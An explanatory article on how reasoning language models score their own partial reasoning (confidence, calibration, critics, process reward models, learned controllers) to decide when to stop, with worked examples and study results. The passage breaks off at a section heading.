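# How AI systems score their own reasoning to decide when to stop

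## What does it mean for an AI system to score its own reasoning and decide when to stop?

A reasoning model is a large language model (a program that generates text one word-fragment, or *token*, at a time) that writes out its working before answering. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) cautions against taking the word "reasoning" literally, since it means only that the model produces an intermediate text, called the *reasoning trace*, that works through the task step by step. OpenAI's o1 popularized reasoning models in 2024, and by 2026 they had become a standard part of new releases.

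While writing a reasoning trace, an AI system can stop and answer at any point or keep going, and each extra token takes time and costs money. Some systems decide by scoring the unfinished reasoning on how confident, coherent or well supported it is. A fixed rule then uses the score to determine whether the system stops, continues or starts again.

The usual training gives a model little direct guidance on when to stop reasoning. In DeepSeek's published recipe for its R1 model, a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem and rewards the model if the answer is right and in the required format. The model receives no reward for the reasoning trace itself. Models trained this way learn to backtrack and correct themselves, but the reward doesn't indicate when further work stops being useful.

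### Stopping too early and too late

An AI system asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5 might produce a trace like the following.

| Step | What the model writes | Trial answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. | 53 |
| 2 | Wait, both lists contain the multiples of 15. There are 6 of those, so 53 − 6 = 47. | 47 |
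| 3 | Check: each block of 15 numbers holds 7, so six blocks give 42, and 91 to 100 add 5. That is 47. | 47 |
| 4 | So adding the two counts and removing the overlap gives 47. | 47 |

A *reasoning step* is one segment of the trace, usually a paragraph or the text between two markers such as "Wait". A *trial answer* is the answer the model gives if the system interrupts the trace after a given step and asks for one immediately.

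Stopping after step 1 is *underthinking*, because the answer is wrong and one more step would have corrected it. Going on to step 4 is *overthinking*, because that step adds nothing. Step 3 is harder to judge, because the check changed nothing here, but only running it could show that.

Overthinking is common, at least in open models. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) took complete reasoning traces from five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and science problems. They extracted trial answers along each trace and found the earliest one that matched the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. A stopping rule that leaves every final answer unchanged could save at most this share, and a real rule will save less because the final answer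 isn't known in advance. Long traces can also introduce errors, since some reach the right answer and then change to a wrong one.

Simple rules err badly in the other direction, by stopping too early. Min and colleagues replayed two of them on the complete traces. One stops as soon as the model's confidence in its trial answer passes 0.95, and the other stops when three trial answers in a row agree. The trial answer was wrong 44% of the time when the confidence rule first fired, and 64% of the time when the agreement rule did. The model would have missed some of those problems anyway, but in 42% of the wrong exits under the confidence rule, and 55% under the agreement rule, the uninterrupted trace went on to reach the right answer. Multiplying these averages suggests that roughly one exit in five under the confidence rule, and one in three under the agreement rule, would have turned a correct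 result into an error. Confidence-based exits were wrong 28% of the time on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, and 61% of the time on the harder 2025 AIME contest. The agreement rule does worse than the confidence rule because a model can repeat the same wrong answer for several steps before correcting it.

### Generating, scoring and deciding

Any system that stops by score runs a loop. The model generates a step or a whole attempt at the problem, and a scoring procedure rates it. A governing module then applies the stopping rule and either ends the work or has the model generate more. If the rule is "stop when the score reaches 0.9", and step 1 above scores 0.6 and step 2 scores 0.93, the system stops after step 2 and answers 47. If step 1 scores 0.95 instead, the system stops there and answers 53.

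Psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) described this arrangement for human memory in *Metamemory*. They divide cognition into an object level, where learning or remembering happens, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. In *monitoring*, the meta level receives information from the object level. In *control*, it starts, continues or stops an action at the object level. A system needs both, because control returns no information about the object level and monitoring can't change what happens there.

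Nelson and Narens's account of how a student studies contains a stopping rule. The student sets a desired level of mastery for each item, judges the current level, and moves on when the judgement reaches the target. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, students told to study each item until they were sure of recalling it later recalled only 49% of the items. The stopping rule was reasonable, but the students greatly overestimated their mastery. Nelson and Narens therefore treat a person's self-report as a reading from an imperfect instrument, like a telescope, whose distortions can be studied without assuming that it gives a true picture of the process inside. This approach also suits a language model's self-reports.

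Language models often monitor their chance of success without using that estimate to control how much they reason. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate their chance of success on 100 problems from 0 to 1, once before solving and once after answering. Higher ratings mostly went with more correct answers, but the models did not share a pattern in how long they reasoned. Anthropic's models tended to write less on problems they had rated highly, several open models wrote more, and no model consistently did extra work after a low rating. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that models have limited ability to estimate how much further effort will help, or to decide when to persist and when to move on.

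Cao and colleagues added the missing control outside the model, in a governing module that uses both ratings to either accept an attempt or start another, up to four in all. Each new attempt receives the earlier answers and the doubts the model wrote down about them, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat the same mistake. In one example, about a network of twenty identical resistors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misread the diagram and answered 4R with a confidence of 0.72. The module triggered a second attempt, which gave the correct answer, 2R, with higher confidence, and the loop ended.

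Using ratings to decide when to retry raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% across 1,859 questions. It averaged 2.4 attempts per question and raised the cost from $0.29 to $0.78. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the ratings. In a test on 100 questions, the full system scored 47.0%, while retrying at random with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%, a difference well within the noise for a sample of this size.

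### Where the score comes from

Cao and colleagues' ratings are an example of *stated confidence*, a probability or label that the model writes when prompted for one. Stated confidence is easy to obtain, even from a commercial model whose workings are secret, but its usefulness depends entirely on how well the model rates its own work.

A system can also use signals from the model's internals, without prompting the model to rate its own answer. A language model assigns a probability to each token it generates. Min and colleagues compute confidence in a trial answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.85. Other researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the current answer is right. A system can also check whether successive trial answers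 agree, which requires no rating from the model and uses only its outputs. Another signal is repetition, where new steps only repeat earlier ones.

Stated confidence and internal signals are both forms of *self-assessment*, because the score comes from the model that produced the reasoning. The alternative is a *critic*, a model or prompt used to score reasoning. The critic may be a different model or the same model with different instructions, in which case its independence is limited. Cao and colleagues use a similar judge to choose among finished attempts, and they hide the self-ratings from it so that it must rely on the reasoning and the answers.

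### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers test a score in two ways, and a score can pass one test while failing the other.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are right. The standard measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

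ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It assigns 90% confidence to five answers, and four of them (80%) are right, a gap of 10 points. It assigns 60% confidence to the other five, and two (40%) are right, a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, where zero would mean perfect calibration.

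*Discrimination* is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often that bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten answers above include six right and four wrong, which make 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 12 pairs and the lower rating in 2, and the two tie in 10. Counting a tie as half a win gives 17 ÷ 24, or about 0.71.

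Adding five points to every rating worsens the ECE to 0.20 but leaves the AUROC at 0.71, because the order of the ratings has not changed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a weakness of AUROC, which doesn't measure whether the confidence numbers are meaningful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) argues instead that AUROC is the fairer test because it ignores the scale, and self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale.

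A score used for stopping decisions must first discriminate, meaning it must separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 70% and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration, with an ECE of zero, but an AUROC of only 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out this combination as a degenerate case. A rule that stops at 60% would end every trace at the first opportunity, and one that stops at 80% would never end any, so no threshold helps. A score that gives 0.02 to every right answer and 0.01 to every wrong one would be a poor estimate of the probability of being right, but a threshold of 0.015 would separate the answers without error. Calibration becomes important when the threshold is meant to represent a probability, as in "stop once the chance of error is below 10%", or when there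 are no labeled examples on which to fit it.

Real models show both patterns. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the ratings that the open model GPT-OSS gave after answering ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.41. A small classifier that combined its before and after ratings, fitted on the 100 marked problems, reduced the ECE to 0.06. Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models to meet all of their criteria, which were an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an ECE of at most 0.15 for each rating and for the combination. The ratings that Google's Gemma 4 gave before solving were little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53, yet the same kind of fitting gave it an ECE of 0.04, lower than Sonnet's 0.09. A low calibration error is therefore fairly easy to obtain, even from ratings that predict correctness poorly. All these figures are rough, since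 one of the nine models got only four problems right.

Even a high AUROC may overstate how good a score is. These tests pool many different problems, so a score can do well just by telling easy problems from hard ones. A stopping rule inside a single trace needs a score that is low at 53 and high at 47. Cao and colleagues found that ratings had a standard deviation of 0.27 across problems, but typically only 0.05 between attempts at the same problem. This result compares whole attempts rather than steps within one, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model's rating will change at the right moment.

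### Effort settings in commercial models

Companies that sell reasoning models mostly rely on stopping behaviour learned in training, and give customers an effort setting to adjust it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, came with five or six effort settings depending on the model, according to Raschka. OpenAI's current guide lists values from "none" to "max", but individual models accept only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, does not accept "none". Within a setting, the models still use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones.

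Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. On each request, the model decides whether to produce a reasoning trace and how long to make it, and the effort level is only "soft guidance". Written instructions can also change this behaviour, but not reliably. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from reasoning.

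Both companies also offer a hard cap on the number of tokens, which stops the model without scoring its reasoning. If the model reaches the cap mid-trace, the customer may pay for the reasoning and receive no answer, so OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. A developer who wants to stop based on a visible score has to build the loop around the model, as Cao and colleagues did. OpenAI's interface hides the reasoning tokens, so an outsider cannot inspect a step or interrupt the trace for a trial answer. Early-exit experiments need that access, which is probably a major reason they rely so heavily on small and mid-sized open models.

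## How does a governing or critic module score a reasoning step?

A developer who builds a loop around a model has to decide what the score should measure. A step can be good in one way and bad in another, and researchers have used a confusing variety of names for these qualities. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts them into four criteria: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. In the earlier counting problem, where the right answer is 47, steps like these would fail them.

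| Criterion | What it asks of a step | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does it agree with the information supplied? | "There are 66 multiples of 3 up to 200." (The question says 100.) |
| Validity | Is it free of errors, given the earlier steps? | "33 and 20 make 53, so 53 numbers qualify." |
| Coherence | Have earlier steps supplied what it relies on? | "Now subtract the 6." (No earlier step mentions a 6.) |
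| Utility | Does it help to reach the right answer? | "So the answer is 47, as found above." |

Groundedness concerns the evidence a step uses, and validity concerns the inference it makes. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate the difference with the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the question states that Einstein died in 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps say only that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, because those facts imply 1955. Neither criterion measures whether the evidence as a whole is enough to answer the question, which is a separate problem for systems that search for information.

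Researchers define a valid reasoning step in at least two ways. In mathematics, a valid step is usually a correct one, such as an accurate calculation. In work on factual questions, a step more often counts as valid if the earlier steps entail it or, more leniently, if it doesn't contradict them. The definition affects when a system stops. The step that arrives at 53 contradicts nothing before it, so a critic that checks only for contradictions would pass it and might end the trace there.

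A step is coherent if the trace has already introduced whatever the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains the 42. Deleting a step from a correct trace can make the next step incoherent but leave it valid, since a reader could work out the missing part. How much a trace may leave out is partly subjective. Two groups of annotators disagreed about whether a science explanation needed the step "A part of something is present in that something."

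The utility of a step can mean progress along a known solution. In the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful if it belongs to a sequence that works, such as 12 − 6 = 6 and then 6 × 4 = 24. Utility can also mean the probability of reaching the right answer from that step. To estimate this probability, the model finishes the problem many times from the same step. If 8 of 10 completions are right, the step scores 0.8. This method needs only the correct final answer, so it is much cheaper than paying people to mark every step.

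The probability version can be misleading when used as a stopping signal. If a model nearly always notices the overlap between the two lists, the step that gives 53 has a high chance of leading to 47, so it gets a high utility score. A high score therefore means that the reasoning is worth continuing from that step, even if the current answer isn't safe to return.

A further measure of utility compares how well a model can predict the right answer with and without the step:

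gain from a step = log P(answer | question, step) − log P(answer | question)

If the step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 2 bits. A step that only repeats 47 barely changes the probability, so its gain is close to zero. The formula requires the right answer, which a live system doesn't have. The system would have to use its current trial answer instead, and that may be wrong.

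### Critics and their instructions

The simplest critic is a language model with a written rubric. Lee and Hockenmaier found such critics in use for all four criteria. Some judge the whole trace, some look for the first wrong step, and some judge one step given the question and everything before it. Only the last format suits a rule that might stop the trace at any point.

Current rubrics use similar criteria but divide them differently. Min and colleagues have an evaluator rate finished traces from 10 to 100 on completeness, coherence, conciseness and justification of the answer. In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026), a teacher model gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 on five dimensions, including coherence, redundancy and the validity of steps. A high redundancy score in that rubric means the solution contains little repetition, so a governing module that relied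 on the label alone would mistake a concise solution for a repetitive one. The rubrics also reflect opinions about good reasoning. Min and colleagues tell their evaluator not to reward repeated verification, so checking the 47 by a second method could lower a trace's conciseness score.

The main alternative is a *process reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra output layer that gives each step a number. Developers train some of these models on human marks for each step, which teaches them to score validity. They train others on how often completions from that step succeed, which teaches them to score utility. Both kinds are called process reward models, and Lee and Hockenmaier note that researchers routinely train on one criterion and test on the other.

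A critic can also be part of the reasoning model. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a single model follows each reasoning step with a short justification and a verdict of right or wrong. No one had labeled the individual steps, so the training reward depends on whether the model's verdict on its final answer is correct. The verdicts on earlier steps improve only indirectly, to the extent that they help the final one. A system that used an earlier verdict to decide when to stop would therefore rely on the part of the critic with the weakest training signal.

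All these methods have trouble with self-correction. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that a wrong step followed by "Wait, this reasoning is not correct" will tend to receive low scores for validity and utility, even though we want the model to correct its mistakes. Reasoning models often correct themselves this way. A governing module that averaged validity over the whole trace would penalize a model for an abandoned answer of 53 even after it had reached 47.

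### Calibration of a single step

Calibration cannot be added to the list because it is a property of many ratings together, which *On Individual Risk* (2014) calls a "groupist" property. If a critic gives a step a 70% chance of being right and the step is wrong, the rating may still belong to a perfectly calibrated set. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) adds that good average calibration guarantees nothing about any individual prediction.

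Researchers can measure calibration at a given position in the reasoning by pooling many traces. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), the expected calibration error of a confidence signal rose from 0.186 at the start of the reasoning to 0.312 at step 7. The study had no labels for individual steps, so it compared confidence at each position with the correctness of the final answer rather than of the step itself.

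A "calibration" score for one step can therefore only measure how well the step's stated certainty fits its support. If 53 is the wrong answer, "The answer must be 53" would score badly, but "This gives 53, unless the lists overlap" would still score well.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) score a reasoning step by how closely the decisiveness of its wording matches the model's internal confidence. A judge model rates decisiveness from 0 to 1, and a separate method estimates the reasoning model's internal confidence in the step. The score is 1 minus the gap between the two, so a step with decisiveness 0.95 and internal confidence 0.60 scores 0.65.

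The "support" in this formula is the model's own confidence, which may have little to do with the evidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an average decisiveness of 0.68 and an average internal confidence between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on how confidence was measured. These averages are close, but the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly. The choice of method also matters. For the same model's traces on AIME competition problems, one method gave an average confidence of 0.73 and another gave 0.91, so a step could pass or fail depending on which method the designer chose.

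### The Metacognitive State Vector

One of the more elaborate scoring schemes is the Metacognitive State Vector, which Sethi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Dream of Electric Emotions?*, proposed for groups of language models working together. Each model in the group, called a node, has five scores from 0 to 100:

- *Emotional response* is a weighted sum of the intensities of several emotions.
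- *Correctness evaluation* combines logical consistency, factual accuracy and suitability to the context.
- *Experiential matching* measures how closely a response resembles existing knowledge and earlier responses.
- *Conflicting information* measures contradictions within the response, between sources and over time.
- *Problem importance* reflects the possible consequences, the urgency and the scope of the task.

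The correctness score is a weighted sum:

correctness = α₁ × logical consistency + α₂ × factual accuracy + α₃ × contextual appropriateness

The weights add up to 1 and may change with the context. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and ratings of 90, 60 and 80, the correctness score is 36 + 24 + 16 = 76.

The five scores determine how much work the group does. A simple question gets a quick answer, which Sethi and colleagues call System 1, after the psychological theory of fast and slow thinking. Low correctness, high conflict or high importance can send the question to System 2, where nodes take roles such as domain expert, critic and synthesizer, each building on earlier output. In 2026, Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu built a working version, described in *Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation*, and suggested ending the System 2 sequence early if successive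 confidence scores are above 85% or conflict scores are below 20%.

Stopping when either condition is met is risky. A response with a confidence of 30% and a conflict score of 10% would meet the second condition, and a model can easily make a mistake without contradicting itself. The step that gives 53 contains no contradiction, so an accurate conflict score would be low and the sequence would end. Requiring both conditions would be safer, though it would still depend on a sound confidence score.

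There is no evidence yet that the scores are accurate. Courchaine and colleagues state that they are "self-reported" and leave their validation to future work. The nodes in their demonstration all run Llama 3.2, a small open model, and rate the query as a whole, so the system doesn't score individual reasoning steps. Of the three questions in the demonstration, the system answered "What is the capital of California?" quickly and sent the other two, about how the fast Fourier transform works and whether people use 10% of their brains, to the slower process. Those choices seem sensible, but Courchaine and colleagues report no accuracy figures and no comparison with a simpler rule.

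The choice of dimensions is also questionable for a system that must decide when to stop. Importance is a property of the problem, so it stays the same however well the reasoning goes. Internal consistency is counted twice, since a contradiction lowers correctness and raises conflict. None of the five dimensions measures utility, which is whether the latest work brought the answer closer. Sethi and colleagues present the scheme as a way to allocate resources and don't claim that it amounts to human-like thinking about thinking.

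In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) used psychologically inspired prompts to make versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 plan, monitor and evaluate their work, while a controller adjusted the effort. Successful self-corrections tripled, but the prompts organize the whole process, so the result doesn't show how much any particular score contributed.

### Choosing actions without scores

A governing module can choose an action without giving the reasoning step an explicit score. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read another model's trace at paragraph breaks and choose one of four actions. *Continue* leaves the reasoning alone, *fast-think* asks for a more concise continuation, *skip-think* tells the model to include only the necessary steps, and *stop-think* tells it to conclude. For the last three, the controller adds a short instruction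 to the trace.

Wen and colleagues trained the controller by trial and error on the final results, so nobody had to define or label a good step. For each problem, they generated a group of traces under the controller's guidance. Traces with wrong answers scored −1 regardless of length, while correct traces scored 1, plus up to 0.5 for being short compared with the other correct traces. For example, three correct traces of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens would score 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

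The controller raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark from 53.3% to 59.0%, and cut the tokens it generated by 47.3%. Without further training, the same controller raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 71.0% to 74.1% and cut its tokens by 53.7%. On a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut tokens by 45.6% but left accuracy about the same. These token counts exclude the controller's own computation, though Wen and colleagues report that total running time also fell.

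Much larger general-purpose models did worse at the same job. With GPT-5.6 Luna choosing the actions, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner scored 76.4% on the MATH-500 competition problems, compared with 85.2% on its own and 88.0% under MetaCtrl. Luna cut too much reasoning on hard problems, whereas MetaCtrl's controller became more cautious as difficulty increased. From the easiest level to the hardest, its share of *continue* actions rose from 65.8% to 77.2%, and its share of *stop-think* actions fell from 15.0% to 5.0%. The controller learned this caution in training, before which it chose *continue* only 0.6% of the time on the hardest problems.

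This approach doesn't require anyone to define "coherence" or "conflict", because training rewards the controller only for the final outcome. But a *stop-think* action comes without a reason, so an outsider can't tell whether the controller stopped because the work was complete or because it was hopeless. An outsider also can't raise the standard for evidence without affecting the rest. Training also fixes the balance between accuracy and length. When Wen and colleagues doubled the reward for brevity, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 82.0%, below the level without any controller.

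### Scoring steps when the model's internals are closed

MetaCtrl needs to pause the reasoner, and many other methods need its token probabilities. A customer of a closed commercial model may not be able to pause it or see those probabilities. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares finished solutions instead. The method samples 20 traces for a problem, identifies those with the right answer, and gives a step high confidence if it resembles what the correct traces have in common.

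The simpler version scores a step by finding the most similar step in each correct trace and averaging those similarities. If the closest matches to "subtract the 6 numbers counted twice" in three correct traces have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the step scores 0.8. A second version represents each trace as a graph of intermediate results and trains a small network to recognize the parts that correct solutions share. This version can handle solutions that do the same calculations in a different order, and once trained it can score a new trace without knowing the right answer.

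Liu and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the reliability of the step, which they separate from the model's own certainty. Their results support the distinction. They tested three open models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of multi-part factual questions. Asking the model for its own probability that a step was true gave an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53 across the nine combinations of model and problem set, roughly the same as guessing. The graph method scored between 0.58 and 0.81 and beat every alternative in seven of the nine.

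The score is better suited to finding mistakes than to stopping a trace. It requires several complete solutions, so the system has already used the tokens that an early exit would save. It may also give a low score to a correct but unusual approach because the other traces contain nothing like it. Without an answer key, the majority answer can be treated as correct, but the score is then only as reliable as that answer. On the factual questions, using majority answers left the AUROC at 0.66 for Phi-4-reasoning but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama 3.1, whose majority-vote traces overlapped with the correct ones only about 28% of the time.

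If a system has enough compute for the extra samples, the scores help with revision. When a model was told that its answer was wrong, also telling it which steps had low confidence improved the success rate of its corrections by up to 13.5%.

### Are the dimensions distinct?

Two scores with different names can measure the same thing. If a critic's scores for coherence and validity always rise and fall together, using both gives a governing module no more information than using one.

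Lee and Hockenmaier compared evaluators across published benchmarks. Evaluators that detected invalid steps well usually also detected incoherent ones well. Skill at judging groundedness predicted skill at judging validity much less well. Skill at judging utility fell in between (R² = 0.69 with validity), and process reward models trained on utility were clearly worse at detecting invalid steps than those trained on validity. These results describe the evaluators' abilities, and a critic might be equally good at judging two quite different dimensions.

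Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, which rates traces written by nine open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each trace from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The judge was given the whole trace and the correct answer. "Faithfulness" here means internal consistency, although other researchers use the word for whether a trace reflects the model's internal process. "Factuality" is close to groundedness.

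Faithfulness, coherence and utility were almost interchangeable, with pairwise rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark. Factuality was less closely correlated with the other three (0.35 to 0.61). Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave nearly the same order as using all four dimensions (a correlation of 0.994). An equal-weight average of the four therefore gives about three quarters of its weight to a single quality, which Pathak and colleagues call logical quality.

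Part of the overlap comes from the rubric. It deducts points from faithfulness for unjustified logical leaps and from coherence for missing connecting logic, so one gap in an argument can lower both scores. Utility loses points for incorrect calculations, which Lee and Hockenmaier would count under validity. The correlations also compare models and benchmarks rather than individual steps, where the dimensions may well be less correlated. The judge was separate from the model being scored and had the answer, so the figures don't show how much the dimensions would overlap when a model rates its own unfinished work.

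Another possible cause is a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences every separate score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve language models as essay graders and found a halo effect that varied widely between them. But no model showed a stronger effect than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on the same essay sets. Overlapping scores may be a general problem with rubrics, so replacing the model with a person wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

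A trace sometimes scores high on one dimension and low on others. Some traces by Phi-4-reasoning received 5 for factuality but 2 or less for faithfulness and utility, because every statement agreed with the problem while the reasoning degenerated into repetition. Knowledge-heavy questions can produce the reverse, a coherent argument that rests on an invented fact. A governing module for such questions has good reason to keep a separate groundedness score, even if it combines the others.

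The judge also gave low scores to self-correction. One small DeepSeek model was asked to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It first found a factor of 4, then found 12, expressed confusion, and repeated its calculations before giving the correct answer, 23. The judge gave the trace 2 out of 5 on all four dimensions. Much of the trace was wasteful, but stopping at the first factor would have produced the wrong answer, 15.

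The reliability of these ratings is uncertain. Human annotators' ratings were within one point of the judge's 78% of the time, but two people choosing at random from a five-point scale would agree that closely 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 is more reassuring. However, when Pathak and colleagues compared the judge with a process reward model, the correlation over all traces was only 0.15.

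Pathak and colleagues used the ratings to define the Filtered Reasoning Score, the average quality of the 10% of traces in which the model was most confident, judged by its token probabilities. The measure is directly relevant to systems that use confidence to decide when to stop. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, narrowing the selection from the most confident half to the most confident tenth raised the average quality from 85.7 to 88.5 out of 100. For Phi-4-reasoning, it lowered the quality from 81.5 to 69.7, even though 79.3% of the answers in that top tenth were correct. Many of those traces contained a short solution followed by repetitive text, and the repetition raised the token probabilities.

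## Can a model be asked mid-reasoning whether it has thought enough?

The most direct way to decide whether a model should stop is to interrupt it and ask. This requires no token probabilities, no second model and no training. Researchers have tried asking models either how confident they are or whether their reasoning so far is sufficient.

### Asking how confident the model is

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Think Just Enough*, ask the first question. Their method works as follows.

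1. Before the model starts, an instruction tells it to assess its confidence periodically with one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).
2. Whenever the model writes "Wait", the system pauses it and asks for a label. The system writes the opening of the reply itself, so the model has to fill in a label and can't slip back into reasoning.
3. If the label is "Almost certain", the system closes the trace and the model gives its final answer. Otherwise the model carries on.
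4. If the model tries to end the trace unprompted, the system asks one last time. If the label is below "Almost certain", the system replaces the ending with another "Wait", which makes the model continue for a while.

Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they are about to check or reconsider something, so it is a natural place to ask. In Kim and colleagues' example, a model has to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. It chooses "Unlikely" at the first "Wait" and continues, then chooses "Almost certain" at a later one and answers −50. It skips a check on a smaller example that the uninterrupted model did. The last step guards against underthinking, though it rarely extends a trace in practice.

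Kim and colleagues tested the method on three open reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters. They used four sets of mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and averaged three runs. They compared the method with DEER, which requests a trial answer at each "Wait" and computes confidence from the answer's token probabilities.

| Model | Uninterrupted | Asking for confidence | DEER |
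|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.8%, 9,260 tokens | 79.2%, 7,512 tokens | 77.5%, 7,529 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3%, 8,148 tokens | 81.3%, 6,624 tokens | 78.8%, 5,630 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66.8%, 7,057 tokens | 67.4%, 5,387 tokens | 68.2%, 5,778 tokens |

Asking models to choose one of ten phrases to describe their confidence cut the average number of tokens by 19% to 24%, and average accuracy did not fall for any model. This worked about as well as DEER, which measures token probabilities. DEER saved more tokens on Qwen3-32B but lost 1.5 points of accuracy, while on the distilled DeepSeek model it was slightly more accurate but used slightly more tokens. The two signals are not the same, however, since the correlation between the chosen phrases and a measure based on token probabilities was only 0.33 on one set of AIME competition problems.

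Compared with fixed instructions to reason a little, a moderate amount or a lot, the method also came close to the accuracy of the best instruction while using substantially fewer tokens, and nobody had to guess the right amount of reasoning in advance.

Kim and colleagues' method does not need access to model internals, which they present as an advantage over DEER. The advantage is small in practice, because the method still has to pause the trace and so, like DEER, works mostly on open models.

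### How solid is the result?

The token savings look solid. Traces became shorter in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, by 10% to 33%. The savings were largest on the fairly easy MATH-500 problems, at 29% to 33%, and mostly smaller on the AIME problems.

The gains in accuracy are much less certain. QwQ-32B's average accuracy rose by 2.4 points, but 2.0 of those came from AIME24, where its score rose from 66.7% to 76.7%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so that rise is equivalent to solving three more. On the other four sets, its average gain was 0.5 points. Across all 15 combinations, accuracy fell in four, but never by more than 1.3 points. The safest reading is that asking for confidence left accuracy roughly unchanged.

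The method depends on a strict threshold. Kim and colleagues tested lower ones with QwQ-32B on AIME24. Accuracy was 70.0% when the model stopped at "Highly likely" and 71.1% at "Very good chance", which is 6.7 and 5.6 points lower than at "Almost certain". Both still beat the uninterrupted model, and the loss amounts to about two problems, so the evidence is thin. Even so, the lower thresholds saved only another 3% to 5% of the tokens, too little to justify the lower accuracy.

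The two lower thresholds gave nearly the same results because the labels are close together at the top of the scale. When the model chose "Very good chance", it usually reached "Highly likely" soon after. A designer cannot set a stricter rule than "Almost certain", since no label distinguishes 91% from 99%.

Kim and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-following model with no separate reasoning phase. Its answers to MATH-500 problems became shorter, but its accuracy dropped much more noticeably than that of the other three models. The researchers suggest that such a model judges its confidence less reliably and tends to answer hastily when stopped, whereas a reasoning model can combine its earlier work into an answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also much smaller than the other three and was questioned every 300 tokens instead of at "Wait", so the type of training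 may not be the only cause.

A harsher test is to ask before the model has done any reasoning. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) gave models a problem with an empty reasoning trace, or a stock sentence in place of one, and asked them to rate their confidence on a similar ten-label scale. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model chose the top label, meaning almost certain, on 77% of MATH-500 problems and 55% of GPQA questions. Letting it answer those immediately lowered its accuracy from 93.0% to 82.6% on MATH-500, and from 47.5% to 29.3% on GPQA. One of the stock sentences states that the model has finished thinking, which may have raised its stated confidence.

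### Asking whether the reasoning is sufficient

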